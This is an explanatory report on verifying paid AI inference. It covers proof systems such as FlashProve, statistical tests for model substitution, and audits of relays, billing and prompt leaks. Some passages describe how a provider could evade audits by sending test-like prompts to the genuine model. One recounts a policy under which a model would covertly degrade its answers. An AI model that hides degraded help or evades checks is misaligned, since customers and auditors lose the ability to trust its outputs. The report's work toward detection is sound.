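# Verifiable computing for AI services: giving customers confidence and letting governments check compliance

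## What does it mean to verify an AI service, and who would benefit?

Verifiable computing is the branch of computer science that studies how someone can check the result of a computation run on a machine they do not control, with much less computation than repeating the work. Customers of AI services are in this position because large language models need specialised chips and engineering staff that few organisations have. Instead, a *provider* runs the model on its own servers and sells access over the internet. The customer sends text, gets text back and pays by the token (a word or a piece of one). Running a trained model is called *inference*. *Verifiable inference* also provides evidence that other people can use to check which model and settings produced the output.

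Customers rarely get such evidence today, and researchers have studied it little. *From Models to Services* (Zhou, Luo and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 120 studies of language models offered as services. About 44% of the studies dealt with whether a model keeps to its rules when someone tries to trick it, either directly as a user or through a malicious web page. A total of 13% dealt with whether customers get what they paid for, whether the service stays up at a bounded cost, or whether anyone can audit its outputs. According to the review, most research on models assumes the provider can be trusted.

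### One request, and who vouches for it

Suppose a firm that writes software for clinics sends a patient's discharge notes to a large model and asks for a one-page summary. It buys access through a *router*, an intermediary that passes each request to one of many providers. The firm has to trust that the router forwarded the notes unchanged and that the provider it picked really serves the model on the price list. A customer who buys through a reseller or gateway cannot check this without an extra mechanism, as Zhou and colleagues point out. Ordinary web encryption protects the notes in transit, but the router's and the provider's machines both decrypt them on arrival.

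Two kinds of machine at the provider handle the readable text. According to Anthropic's *Confidential Inference via Trusted Virtual Machines*, the company runs its Claude models with an API server, which takes in the prompt, splits it into tokens and runs most of the logic around the request, and an inference server, which runs the model. Before the model starts, the provider may add its own instructions, called a system prompt, which the customer normally never sees. The firm relies on the provider's word that these instructions are the same as when the firm tested the service.

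Running the model is the expensive part, so it gives the provider the strongest reason to cut corners. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) lists several ways to do so. The provider could send the request to a smaller model when traffic is heavy. It could also round the right model's *weights* (the numbers learned in training) to fewer bits, skip some of the model's layers, cut off part of a long document, allow less hidden reasoning before the answer, or return a stored answer to a similar question. Each of these saves money, and none shows in the text of the answers if the provider does it only occasionally.

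The summary travels back the same way, and both the provider and the router could edit it. The firm then receives a bill based on the number of tokens used, including reasoning tokens it never sees, and it has no independent way to count them. The notes may still be in somebody's logs. Some providers offer *zero data retention* (ZDR), a contractual promise not to store prompts and responses after processing a request. The firm can't check whether the provider keeps this promise, and ZDR doesn't stop the provider from reading the notes while the request is running.

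### Checking work without redoing it

Customers usually cannot check an AI service by running the model again and comparing the results. Owners of closed models do not share the weights, and a customer who could run the model would have little need for the provider.

Computer scientists have known since the 1970s that checking a computation can take far less work than repeating it. In 1977 Rūsiņš Freivalds published a test for matrix multiplication, which makes up most of the arithmetic inside a language model. To check a claim that matrices A and B multiply to give C, the verifier picks a random vector r of zeros and ones and tests whether A(Br) equals Cr. For matrices with n rows and n columns, the schoolbook multiplication takes about n³ steps and the test takes about 3n². A wrong C passes one test with probability at most one half, so its chance of passing twenty independent tests is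 less than one in a million. When n is 10,000, twenty tests take about 1/170 as many steps as repeating the multiplication. Zhou and colleagues describe a system called Slalom that applies this test to neural-network layers computed on an untrusted graphics chip.

Methods for checking arbitrary computations took longer to develop. In *The Knowledge Complexity of Interactive Proof Systems* (1985), Shafi Goldwasser, Silvio Micali and Charles Rackoff introduced both zero-knowledge proofs and interactive proofs, in which a checker puts random challenges to a prover. In *Checking Computations in Polylogarithmic Time* (1991), László Babai and three colleagues showed that one trustworthy personal computer could, in principle, check the work of a group of unreliable supercomputers. Theorists of the period often assumed that the prover had unlimited computing power, which no company has. Goldwasser,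 Yael Kalai and Guy Rothblum dropped that assumption in *Delegating Computation: Interactive Proofs for Muggles* (2008). In *Non-Interactive Verifiable Computing* (2010), Rosario Gennaro, Craig Gentry and Bryan Parno formally defined verifiable computing, in which a weak client outsources a function to an untrusted worker and can check the answer with substantially less effort than computing it would take.

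None of these authors had chatbots in mind, but some of the mathematics carries over well. According to Shahabi's *GKR for LLM Inference Proving*, the 2008 protocol suits deep, layered neural networks, whose depth many other proof systems handle poorly.

Work on verifiable AI often uses the term *commitment*, which *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (Balan, Learney and Wood, 2025) defines as a short published fingerprint of some data, such as a model's weights. The fingerprint reveals nothing about the data, and whoever published it cannot later pass off different data as the original.

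A *zero-knowledge proof* lets someone check that a statement is true without learning anything else. An AI provider could use one to prove that the weights with a certain fingerprint produced a given answer from a given prompt, while keeping the weights secret. A *zkSNARK* is a compact zero-knowledge proof that needs no back-and-forth between the provider and the checker.

*Soundness* means that a false statement has only a negligible probability of passing the check. It protects the customer against a cheating provider. Song aims for a probability of about one in a trillion that, over the whole life of a service, any response with more faulty computation than a published threshold passes the check.

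Another approach uses a *trusted execution environment* (TEE), a protected area of a computer whose memory the machine's operator is not supposed to be able to read or alter. In a process called *attestation*, the hardware signs a report of which software is loaded there. The customer then needs to trust the chip's designer and manufacturer, and the way they manage their keys, as FAR.AI's *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026) explains in its account of a meeting of more than 100 researchers and engineers on such methods. A TEE therefore shifts some of the customer's trust from the AI company to the chip's designer and manufacturer.

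### What a provider could promise

*What Does Verifiable Inference Get You?* (2025), by Grace Kind, a writer on AI, uses a formula to describe what should be verified. The output O should equal M_P(I), where M is the model, P is its settings (such as how much randomness to allow) and I is the input. A dishonest provider can tamper with any of the four, so a customer would want a guarantee for each. The formula doesn't cover two further guarantees, that the bill is correct and that the data stays private.

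| Property | What the customer would learn | Example of a breach |
|---|---|---|
| Right input | The model received the text the customer sent | The server drops half of a long document |
| Right weights | The advertised model, at the advertised precision, did the work | A smaller or compressed model answers at busy hours |
| Right settings and hidden instructions | The agreed settings and system prompt applied | The provider cuts the model's reasoning short |
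| Unaltered output | The answer is what the model produced for this request | A router edits the answer |
| Honest billing | The bill matches the tokens used | The provider charges for tokens that never existed |
| Confidentiality | Nobody outside an agreed boundary could read or keep the data | Prompts end up in a log that staff can search |

On a strict reading, any secret system prompt breaks Kind's input guarantee, because the model receives something the customer did not send. Companies treat these prompts as trade secrets and are unlikely to disclose them. Song proposes that the provider commit to the hidden prompt along with the weights. The clinic firm would then know that the prompt had not changed since the provider published the fingerprint, but not what it contained.

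"Right weights" also needs more care than it seems to. Language models usually pick their words partly at random, and the same model on a different chip, or in a different batch of requests, gives slightly different numbers. Zhou and colleagues therefore define honest service with two conditions that must hold for every request x:

D(S(x), M(x)) ≤ ε and cost(x) = price(tokens(x))

Here M(x) is the probability distribution of outputs that the contracted model would produce, S(x) is the distribution that the real service produces, and D measures the distance between them. The allowance ε covers harmless numerical differences. Both distributions include the hidden reasoning. The billing condition requires the amount charged to equal the published price of the tokens actually used. A provider can meet one condition and fail the other. For example, if it makes the model reason far longer than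 the contracted model would but bills accurately for every token, it meets the billing condition and fails the model condition. A customer who sees only single answers cannot detect either kind of breach.

### Correct, private, true and safe

The first five rows of the table concern correctness, and the last concerns confidentiality. A guarantee of one tells a customer nothing about the other. The term "zero-knowledge" can cause confusion because, in a proof of inference, it normally means protecting the provider's secrets from the customer. The provider still reads the discharge notes and could sell them while issuing flawless proofs. Song states explicitly that the proof shows possession of a valid record of the computation but not which chip did the work, so it cannot show who else had access to that chip.

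A service that keeps prompts private isn't necessarily verifiable, either. Much of the research on computing with encrypted prompts assumes what cryptographers call a curious provider, which follows the procedure but would like to read the prompt. A provider that departs from the procedure and runs a cheaper model may still keep the prompt private. Getting both guarantees requires a protocol designed to provide both. *Private and Verifiable Outsourcing of Open-Weight LLM Inference* (Gupta, Katz and Miers, 2026) proposes one for models whose weights are public.

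Neither guarantee means that the answer is true. Chainlink's *Verifiable Inference in Artificial Intelligence*, a vendor's explainer, defines verifiable inference as a guarantee that a model executed correctly and adds that this makes outputs "accurate and trustworthy". But correct execution does not ensure accuracy. If the model misreads a dose in the discharge notes, the proof will still be valid, because it shows only that the advertised model produced the output. Song also rules out any guarantee that what external tools feed into the model is true.

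Verification helps somewhat with safety. An outside group may test a model for dangerous behaviour and publish the results, but those results are weak evidence of how a modified version would behave. FAR.AI notes that proof of which version is running would let a user or auditor check whether it is the one that was tested. The proof does not make poor tests any better.

### Three claims

Advocates say that verification would let people trust paid AI services. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026), published with a prototype called FlashProve, argues that users cannot tell whether their answers come from the model the developer names, because a router may have substituted another to save money or an attacker may have tampered with the text. Ben Harack of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative writes in *AI Verification* (2026) that people, companies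 and countries are less likely to buy products they cannot trust.

Providers would benefit as well. *Anthropic Releases FlashProve* (Razzaq, 2026) lists detecting tampering with a lab's own servers among Anthropic's proposed uses. *Anthropic’s FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you* (Constantin, 2026) adds that independent evaluators could confirm that the model they test is the one the public gets. None of this shows whether ordinary customers would look at a proof or pay extra for one.

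Advocates also expect verification to open sensitive fields such as health care and finance to AI. Harack writes that users could employ AI "more confidently in broader and more sensitive domains", though he says this depends on systems much more secure than those now on sale. Companies with a commercial interest express fewer reservations. Chainlink presents verifiable inference as a remedy for the risks of AI in decentralised finance and institutional operations. Arbitrum Foundation's *The agent economy has a verification problem* says the difference between a statement that is trusted and one that can be checked will soon matter to customers in "compliance-heavy domains".

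In *Verifiable Compute & Building Trust in Agentic Supply Chains*, a talk hosted by FAR.AI, a speaker with less to gain describes the work of regulating health technology. The speaker says that many of those under oversight submit screenshots pasted into PDFs as evidence, and asks whether "social trust" can still be enough once AI is part of patient care. The claim that proof would let AI services into regulated fields holds only if the lack of proof is what keeps them out. There is some reason to doubt this, because Zhou and colleagues observe that finance, health care and government commonly run models in environments that the customer controls or audits.

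The last claim is that verification could help governments check compliance. Balan and colleagues suggest that authorities under the European Union's AI Act could check cryptographic proofs of compliance. Constantin reports that Anthropic envisions regulators confirming that a provider's chips serve only approved models. Anthropic also hopes proofs could help verify compliance with "pacing" rules, which are agreed limits on the speed of AI development.

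In *Beyond Training*, Ansari (2026) compared the computing-power thresholds in European, American and British policy and found that they all apply only to training models, not to using them.

The stakes are higher between countries. In *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), Harack, Trager and colleagues define verification as any process by which states can assess each other's compliance with an agreement, with one side as the prover and the other as the verifier. They judge that states could not verify rules on data-centre computing today, but probably could after about five years of serious effort. Both kinds of government check require more than the clinic firm needs. The firm is checking only its own summary, so a proof attached to it can be enough. A regulator enforcing a ban needs to know that the provider ran nothing else, and no number of valid proofs about individual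 answers can establish that.

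## How often do paid AI services deliver something other than what was promised?

Nobody appears to have published a representative estimate of how often paid AI services deliver something other than what was promised. That would require drawing a random sample of requests from across the market and checking what each customer received. Researchers have instead tested services they had some reason to examine, and security firms and AI companies have disclosed individual incidents. This evidence shows that customers sometimes get the wrong model or have their prompts leaked, and that at least one leading developer planned to weaken some answers without telling the customer. It gives little idea of the overall rate, and there is hardly any evidence on billing.

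The cause matters too. A provider commits fraud when it knowingly serves a cheap model at the price of an expensive one. It makes an error when an engineer loads the wrong settings. In a breach, an outsider steals data that the provider meant to protect. A provider may also be following a policy it has disclosed, perhaps deep in a long technical document. The clinic firm could receive the same poor summary through fraud, error or policy, and could not tell which from the summary alone.

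### Comparing a service with the genuine model

Model equality testing checks a provider that sells access to a model whose weights are public. The tester runs those weights on a trusted machine, sends the same prompts to the provider, and uses statistics to decide whether both sets of answers could have come from the same model. The test needs many answers because a small model can easily produce the same sentence as a large one, but each model's answers show characteristic patterns over a large sample.

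Irena Gao, Percy Liang and Carlos Guestrin introduced the method in *Model Equality Testing* (2024). They measured the difference between two sets of answers with a statistic called the maximum mean discrepancy, or MMD. In the form that Cai, Shi and colleagues used in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025), the formula is:

MMD² = E[k(x, x′)] + E[k(y, y′)] − 2E[k(x, y)]

Here x and x′ are two answers from the provider, y and y′ are two answers from the genuine model, E is the average over many such pairs, and k is the number of positions at which two answers have the same token. If the provider runs the genuine model, the three averages are equal and the result is zero.

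For example, suppose the prompt asks for "heads" or "tails", and the genuine model picks heads 50% of the time while a substitute picks it 70% of the time. Two answers from the substitute match with probability 0.7² + 0.3² = 0.58. The probability is 0.5 for two answers from the genuine model, and also 0.5 for one answer from each model. MMD² is therefore 0.58 + 0.5 − 2 × 0.5 = 0.08.

Real samples never give exactly zero, so the tester needs to know how large a value could arise by chance. The tester pools all the answers, splits them at random into two new groups and recalculates the value. Cai and colleagues did this 1,000 times for each test. If fewer than 5% of the random splits give a value as large as the original, the tester concludes that the provider's answers do not follow the genuine model's distribution.

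In the summer of 2024, Gao and colleagues applied their test to 31 commercial endpoints, each of which was one provider's entry point for one model. All of them offered one of four Llama models, whose weights Meta had released. The answers from 11 of the 31 differed from those produced by Meta's weights. If all 31 had run those weights unaltered, a test at the usual 5% level would flag only one or two by chance, so most of these differences were probably real.

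These deviations were not necessarily fraud. A provider changes the distribution of answers when it compresses the weights to save memory, adds a hidden watermark to the text or makes a mistake in its software, and it may have told customers about the compression. The sample also covered only one developer's models, at a time when the market was quite different. Gao and colleagues found deviations in about a third of endpoints, but that figure can't be applied to AI services in general.

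### What a customer can miss

Cai and colleagues studied how a dishonest provider could get past such tests. They found that customers can catch crude substitutions fairly easily but can hardly catch subtle ones.

One approach is to train a program to recognise each model's writing style. In earlier research, this method told different models apart with about 98% accuracy, and larger and smaller models in the same series with about 80%. Cai and colleagues tested whether it could tell four models from their compressed versions, using 10,000 training samples from each version. Accuracy ranged from 48.7% to 51.7%, no better than random guessing.

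Asking the model what it is works even less well. The researchers asked several models identity questions 500 times each. The models could usually name their family and developer, but they correctly answered fewer than 5% of questions about their size or compression. A provider can also add a hidden instruction such as "You are LLaMA", which in the tests made other companies' models misidentify themselves much of the time.

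Model equality testing did better, but only on large models. The researchers ran the test with 25 prompts and answers of up to 50 tokens, and measured its *power*, the probability that it catches a real substitution. For compressed versions of smaller models, the power stayed below 20% and was usually close to 5%. The test also flags an honest provider 5% of the time, so at that power its result gives almost no information. For larger models, the test could detect compression when every answer came from the compressed version, but its power dropped when only a fifth of them did.

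The formula explains why occasional substitution is so hard to see. If a provider sends a share π of requests to the substitute, the MMD² between its answers and the genuine model's shrinks by a factor of π². The number of requests needed to detect the difference grows by roughly 1/π². In the heads-or-tails example:

| Share of requests sent to the substitute | MMD² | Requests needed, relative to full substitution |
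|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.08 | 1 |
| 50% | 0.02 | 4 times |
| 20% | 0.0032 | 25 times |
| 1% | 0.000008 | 10,000 times |

This is less alarming than it looks because rare substitution also saves less money. A provider that cuts its costs by 80% on 1% of requests saves only 0.8% overall. If testers could sample ordinary traffic, they would at least make large-scale cheating risky.

A provider may be able to tell a test from ordinary traffic. Cai and colleagues describe a provider that compares incoming prompts with known benchmark questions, sends any that look like a test to the genuine model, and sends the rest to a cheaper one. Statistics cannot correct for this, because the tester's sample did come from the genuine model.

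Some providers return log probabilities along with the text. These show the probability the model assigned to each token, and they reveal small changes much more clearly than text does. But of 11 providers that Cai and colleagues listed in March 2025, four returned none and two returned them for only one token at each position. Several large providers also removed or restricted a related feature after researchers used it to reconstruct the model's full set of probabilities. The same information helps competitors copy a model, which gave the providers a reason to restrict it.

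### Shadow services and relays

The most worrying figures on substitution concern unofficial services. Anthropic and OpenAI do not officially support users in mainland China, and a grey market of "relay services" now passes requests to their models. In June 2026 China's Ministry of State Security warned that these services could leak data and send it across borders without authorisation, according to The Star's *Leaks and backdoors* (2026).

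Researchers also use such services. *AEX* (Guan, 2026) describes an audit by Zhang and colleagues of "shadow APIs", unofficial endpoints advertised as working like the official ones. The auditors identified 17 of these services in 187 academic papers. In fingerprint tests, which look for patterns typical of a particular model, 45.83% of the evaluated endpoints failed. The services' performance differed from that of the official ones by up to 47.21%. Some endpoints passed the fingerprint tests but still behaved differently from the official service.

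These numbers are high, but they describe the part of the market where one would most expect trouble, and 47.21% is the largest gap the auditors found, not a typical one. Even so, the audit raises a problem for published science, because the results in any of the 187 papers may come from a different model than the one named in the paper.

Relays have become cheap to test. Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, use the fact that language models are bad at making random choices. When asked to pick a number from a list, each model tends to favour certain numbers. The researchers send a relay 250 requests covering five such questions and compare the pattern of choices with stored answers from the developer's own service. Each question yields a *p*-value, the probability of seeing a difference at least this large by chance if the two services behave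 identically. The Cauchy combination test merges the five *p*-values into one.

With this merging step, one revealing question can be enough to flag a relay. If one question gives a *p*-value of 0.0001 and the other four give 0.5, the combined value is about 0.0005, far below the usual threshold of 0.05. A simple average of the five would be about 0.4, and the relay would pass.

Miao and colleagues tested all 240 ways of substituting one model for another among 16 models from 10 families. They report high detection rates at an estimated $0.003 to $0.048 per audit. The researchers chose the substitutes in this controlled experiment, so it measures how well the test works, not how many relays cheat.

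A relay can also fail the test while serving the right model. Miao and colleagues found that even small changes to the settings could make some models fail. The test cannot distinguish a substituted model from the right model with a hidden prompt, a search tool or some other addition.

By the rough scaling above, detecting a relay that cheats on 1% of requests would take about 2.5 million requests, which would cost between $30 and $480 at these prices. That is affordable, but few ordinary customers ask for a random number 2.5 million times, and a relay that noticed could send all of those requests to the genuine model. Miao and colleagues can estimate the share of substituted requests in simulations, but only by assuming that the relay does not treat test prompts differently.

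### When the developer changes the model itself

Testing a relay requires a reference that the tester trusts, normally the model developer's own service. An episode in June 2026 gave customers some reason to question that trust.

On 9 June Anthropic published a technical report, called a system card, to accompany its new model, Claude Fable 5. *Notes on Inference Integrity*, an essay from the research organisation Forethought, describes the card's provision for customers who used the model for "frontier LLM development", which the terms of service did not allow. If an automatic classifier detected such use, Anthropic would make the answers worse without telling the customer. It could do so by altering the prompt, fine-tuning a small set of additional weights, or using "steering vectors", numbers added to the model's internal calculations to push its behaviour in a chosen direction.

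Anthropic reversed the provision after a public outcry. Requests that trigger the classifier now go to another model, Opus 4.8, and the customer can see when this happens.

Anthropic had published the policy before customers complained about it, so "fraud" is the wrong word, but customers could not tell whether the policy had affected a particular answer. Forethought argues that the arrangement plausibly conflicted with Claude's Constitution, which sets out how Anthropic wants the model to behave. Under the Constitution, Claude should make clear any way in which it is failing to help, and should not deceptively hold back.

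An outside tester would probably have missed the degradation. A request to pick a random number would not have set off a classifier meant to detect AI research. The tester also could not have run the genuine model for comparison, since Anthropic does not release its weights. Even a commitment to the weights would not have been enough, because altering a prompt or adding a steering vector leaves the original weights unchanged. A guarantee against such changes has to cover the entire computation, including any classifier and whatever it triggers.

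Forethought's larger concern is that a company could use the same machinery on a particular topic, political party or person. The company could switch such a change on and off quickly, and governments might press it to do so. The essay offers no evidence that any company has done this. The public learned of the Fable case because Anthropic disclosed it in writing. The essay asks AI companies to pledge not to use undisclosed interventions, and to apply their published standards to the whole system and not only to the trained model. The author concedes that such pledges give rather weak protection and says that third-party checks should probably follow.

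### Bills that nobody can check

No published study appears to have measured how often AI providers overcharge. Providers do have the opportunity to overcharge. Zhou and colleagues point out that customers can see what a provider served and how much it charged only through the interface they use to send requests.

If the developer has published its tokeniser, the program that splits text into tokens, anyone can recount the tokens in the prompt and the visible answer, but customers cannot check the count for hidden reasoning this way.

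A customer might be billed for 4,500 output tokens but see only 500 of them, with the provider reporting the other 4,000 as reasoning. If the model used only 3,200 reasoning tokens, the customer has paid about 22% too much for the output and can't tell from the answer. The cause might be deliberate padding or a bug in the metering software.

For a model with public weights, a tester could run the same prompts independently and compare the average length of the reasoning, which would reveal large overcharges. But reasoning length varies a lot between runs, so an overcharge of a few per cent would be hard to find. For a closed model, the tester has no independent figure to compare with.

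Zhou and colleagues searched for research on this subject, using terms such as "token count verification" and "billing audit". They also compared their definition of honest service with seven groups of standards and regulations, none of which covered it from the customer's point of view. Researchers have proposed ways for providers to prove their token counts, but Zhou and colleagues found that customers cannot use any of the cryptographic or hardware protections against a provider unless that provider cooperates.

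Providers have a motive to inflate hidden counts, and customers have almost no way to catch them. The lack of documented overcharging is therefore weak evidence that bills are accurate, though it isn't evidence of widespread cheating either.

### Prompts that other people read

The evidence on data is much stronger, thanks mainly to the industrial security company Dragos. Between July and November 2026, its researchers sent widely used AI services about two million prompts, each containing fake secrets. HD Moore (2026), the company's chief research officer, published the results in *Three breaches, endless leaks*.

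KBY Technologies' *Dragos Canary Prompts Found Theft at Three AI Providers* explains how the secrets worked as "canaries", planted data that reveals theft when someone uses it. Some were web links that existed nowhere else. Others were real keys to Amazon's cloud service that opened only empty accounts, where Dragos logged all activity. When someone tried a key, Dragos could trace it to one prompt and see which model, router and privacy setting that prompt had used.

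Dragos found attackers stealing prompts from three hosting providers, none of which knew until Dragos told them (Constantin, 2026, *Dragos planted 2m secrets in AI prompts and caught 3 hacked providers*). In the largest theft, the attackers took every request that Dragos sent to one provider during a few short windows in late October, along with a couple of hundred keys. They tested some of the keys within hours. One attacker appears to have been inside two of the providers at once, because someone used secrets from both together on a single rented server. Real customers' requests were passing through the same systems, and Dragos considers it almost certain that the attackers copied those too.

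Some of the stolen keys came from requests that the provider had rejected before any model ran. Dragos infers that the attackers were copying traffic as it arrived. If so, zero data retention could not have helped, since it governs what the provider keeps after processing a request. In the other two breaches, some of the stolen prompts carried a zero-data-retention flag.

Sellers can also read prompts themselves, without anyone breaking in. On an open marketplace where sellers compete to run models at the lowest price, Dragos caught some of them logging requests and looking through them. One seller, on a home broadband connection in France, took passwords from two prompts and typed them by hand into Dragos's test servers.

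Dragos also found a router that was forwarding some of its traffic to this marketplace without disclosing it. The operator told Dragos that the forwarding had stopped. Dragos traced about 2,000 routes, and several hundred passed through a system it could not identify. Even if the clinic firm chose its router carefully, a stranger could still read the discharge notes.

Dragos also accuses an unnamed Chinese AI lab of ignoring privacy settings. The lab's systems opened links from more than half of the prompts sent to its models, including about two-thirds of those marked "zero data retention" (ZDR) or "no data collection". This also happened when Dragos reached the models through American hosting companies. In one case, someone posted the link from a prompt in a chat on the workplace app Feishu 24 days after Dragos sent the prompt. Within two minutes, people had opened the link on six devices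 in Beijing and Shanghai. Dragos had given the provider only the first eight characters of the link, so KBY Technologies concludes that whoever posted it had a stored copy of the full prompt, although a stored copy of the link alone would have been enough.

The evidence varies in strength. A stranger who logs in with a planted key has almost certainly read the prompt or stolen data taken from it. An opened link is weaker evidence because an automatic security scanner could have opened it, and Dragos also recorded large American providers opening links, according to *Data processing incidents at the inference providers behind OpenRouter* (2026). The method misses anyone who reads a prompt and leaves the bait alone, so three breaches is a minimum for the services Dragos tested. It cannot be turned into a rate because two million is the number of prompts, not providers.

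### How the companies responded

OpenRouter, a large router that handled many of these requests, acted quickly. On 22 November, it announced in *Data Processing Incidents on Inference Providers* (2026) that it had removed three providers, withdrawn ZDR status from 125 endpoints and notified all customers who might be affected. It added that the tests had shown no breach of OpenRouter itself.

The 125 endpoints include some that the researchers had flagged and others that OpenRouter removed as a precaution, so the figure is not a count of broken promises. OpenRouter had not named the three removed providers by 1 December, and Dragos has not named the three that attackers breached, so it is unclear whether they are the same companies.

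OpenRouter is now adapting the canary method to run such checks continuously, and it is also looking for providers that forward requests to third parties. Endpoints that lost their ZDR status must pass validation to regain it. This should give customers more reason to trust the label than a provider's promise alone, although canaries can reveal leaks but not rule them out.

Several providers published their own notices. Together's notice is about leaked prompts from June and July 2026, and Novita's is about requests to models from the Chinese developer MiniMax. Phala, which sells inference inside secure hardware, issued a preliminary incident report.

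MiniMax has given the most detailed public explanation of a broken ZDR promise. *OpenRouter, 미니맥스 프롬프트를 제3자가 읽은 정황에 ZDR 표시 뗐다* (송, 2026) reported that OpenRouter had emailed users to warn that a third party might have read their prompts to MiniMax models and the models' answers. The warning was based on a test in which someone or something opened links planted by a researcher 40 to 130 hours after the researcher sent them.

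MiniMax replied on 24 November that its security monitoring was responsible. The system had extracted links from some requests, including ZDR requests, stored them in security logs and automatically opened some of them. MiniMax said that the logs held only links and IP addresses, and that apart from the opened links it had found no sign of prompts or answers reaching third parties. It remains unconfirmed whether MiniMax is also the lab that Dragos accuses.

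On this account, a security tool operated without regard to a privacy promise; nobody stole anything, and perhaps nobody meant to deceive customers. The risk to customers is much the same either way, since a private link can open a confidential document. Atlas Cloud, which resells MiniMax models, told customers who used three of them to treat any secret they had sent as exposed and to replace leaked keys and passwords. MiniMax says it has switched the mechanism off on the routes it has confirmed. It has also deleted the recorded links from its security logs, which will make its account harder for anyone else to check.

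## Can a mathematical proof show which model answered?

A cryptographic proof can show that an answer came from the model with a particular published fingerprint. In November 2026 Anthropic's FlashProve did this for a model with 400 billion parameters (weights). In the main test, however, each proof checked only one output token from an integer version of the model, and proving took 70 to 95 times as much chip time as running the model.

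### A check small enough to do by hand

Freivalds' test checks whether C is the product of matrices A and B by comparing A(Br) with Cr for a random vector r. For example, if A has the rows (1, 2) and (3, 4) and B has the rows (5, 6) and (7, 8), then C has the rows (19, 22) and (43, 50). Suppose a provider reports 51 instead of 50.

Proof systems do their arithmetic in a *finite field*, which means that they choose a prime number, divide every result by it and keep only the remainder. With the prime 97 and the random vector r = (10, 3), the check runs as follows:

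- Br = (5×10 + 6×3, 7×10 + 8×3) = (68, 94)
- A(Br) = (256, 580), which leaves the remainders (62, 95)
- Cr = (256, 583), which leaves the remainders (62, 1)

The second remainders differ, so the checker rejects the product. The false entry shifts that result by exactly the second number in r, so the checker misses the error only when that number is 0, which happens one time in 97. Solberg (2026) notes in *Sable*, a paper on a competing proof system, that FlashProve uses a 64-bit field. With a prime of that size, the checker would miss the error about one time in 18 quintillion.

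For matrices this small, the check takes 12 multiplications, more than the 8 needed to compute the product itself. It saves work on the far larger matrices inside a language model.

The finite field also creates a loophole. If the provider had reported 147 instead of 50, every test would have passed, because both numbers leave the remainder 50 when divided by 97. A proof system therefore has to show that no number in the computation grew large enough to wrap around. Solberg uses a prime of about two billion because small primes make proving fast. A single sum inside a language model can reach a quarter of that size, and much of the design work in Sable goes into proving that no number wraps around.

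### From one product to a whole model

A customer can't run this check on a closed model, because it requires A, which contains the secret weights. Proof systems avoid this problem by combining a commitment to the weights with a method for reducing billions of equations to a few random tests. Sable is a good example, though the details vary between systems.

The provider starts by committing to the weights. It treats them as points on a polynomial curve and computes more points on the same curve, a technique known as a Reed–Solomon code. Sable doubles the length of the data this way, so changing even one weight changes the values at more than half of the positions in the extended data. The provider then puts the extended data through a hash function, which turns any data into a short number, and hashes the results together until only one number, the fingerprint, remains. The provider can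 later reveal the values at a few positions, with the hashes that connect them to the fingerprint, and anyone can confirm that they belong to the committed data.

Next the provider runs the model on the customer's prompt and records every intermediate number. When Qwen2.5-32B, an open model with 32 billion parameters, processes a text of 16,384 tokens, the record contains about 600 billion numbers.

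Every step in the record has to satisfy an equation in the finite field. Matrix products give sums like the ones above. For rounding, the provider also records the remainder. To divide 583 by 16 and round down, for example, it records the quotient 36 and the remainder 7, then proves that 583 = 16 × 36 + 7 and that the remainder lies between 0 and 15. Functions such as exponentials have no simple equation of this kind, so the system has a fixed table of their inputs and outputs, and the provider proves that every pair it used appears in the table.

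The provider then has to prove all of these equations without showing the numbers. Consider a list of just two numbers, a and b. They define a straight line, f(t) = (1 − t)a + tb, which equals a at t = 0 and b at t = 1. Changing either number moves the line everywhere except possibly at one point, so the value of f at a random t almost always exposes the change. The same idea works for whole matrices, with one variable for each binary digit of the row and column numbers. If Ã, B̃ and C̃ are the extended versions of the three matrices, the matrix product becomes:

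C̃(u, v) = Σₖ Ã(u, k) × B̃(k, v)

Here u and v are random points, and k runs over the columns of A. The sumcheck protocol halves the number of terms in this sum at each step, until the checker needs only one value of Ã and one value of B̃.

If A holds a layer's weights, B holds the previous layer's output. The provider can therefore prove the value of B̃ from the previous layer's equations, and repeat this layer by layer from the answer back to the prompt, which the customer already has. That leaves one or more claims about the weights at random points, which the provider proves by opening the commitment.

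The provider derives the random points by hashing everything it has committed to so far, so the checker does not have to be online to choose them. The provider cannot know a point before it has fixed the numbers that point will test. To make the proof zero-knowledge, a system also mixes in random numbers that hide the real ones. The customer's computer then recomputes some hashes and checks some short equations, which requires neither the weights nor a graphics chip.

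### FlashProve on a large model

Until recently, such proofs were practical only for much smaller models. According to Solberg, zkLLM (2024) could prove an inference by a model with up to 13 billion parameters in under 15 minutes. A later system, VerInf, produced a proof for the same large model that Anthropic later used. *17秒验明AI“真身”！Anthropic开源可证明推理系统，能抓模型调包* (孙, 2026) reports that VerInf took 14.3 hours on a single DGX Spark, a desktop computer, to prove the processing of 1,000 tokens. The proof was 93.6 GB, and checking it took 17.7 hours on 20 processor cores.

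FlashProve's proofs are thousands of times smaller. Anthropic's Frontier Red Team built the system with researchers at EPFL, MIT and the cryptography company StarkWare, and tested it on Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, a *mixture of experts* model. Many of the model's layers contain 128 alternative blocks of weights. Each token passes through only one of them, plus one block that all tokens share, so it uses about 17 billion of the model's 400 billion parameters. FlashProve records and proves only the blocks that ran. It also proves that each token went to the right block, without revealing which one.

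Before serving any requests, the provider takes about 39 minutes to commit to the weights. According to Solberg, one commitment covers at most 688,127 batches of 24 requests, or about 16.5 million requests. There is a limit because each batch of proofs reveals a few more positions of the encoded weights, and Song explains that anyone who collected enough of them could reconstruct the weights. One chip would take almost five years to reach the limit, but a thousand chips would reach it in less than two days.

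The provider sends the customer the reply first and proves it afterwards. The prover runs on one Nvidia H100, a data-centre chip, with 24 processor cores and about 290 GB of ordinary memory, from which it loads the weights piece by piece. Proving a single request takes about 58 seconds, and proving a batch of 24 takes about 223 seconds because the requests share part of the work. Each request can contain up to 1,024 tokens, and at that length the batch works out at 110 tokens a second. Razzaq reports about 123 tokens a second for batches of 64, but according to the project's own guide, that setting is unreliable on chips with 80 GB of memory.

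The customer downloads about 6.5 MB once for each commitment and 18.78 MB for each proof. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* that checking takes 17 seconds on 24 processor threads, or 21 seconds on one, so an ordinary laptop could do it. The download is a bigger burden, since 1,024 tokens of English text are only about 4 KB.

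### What one proof covers

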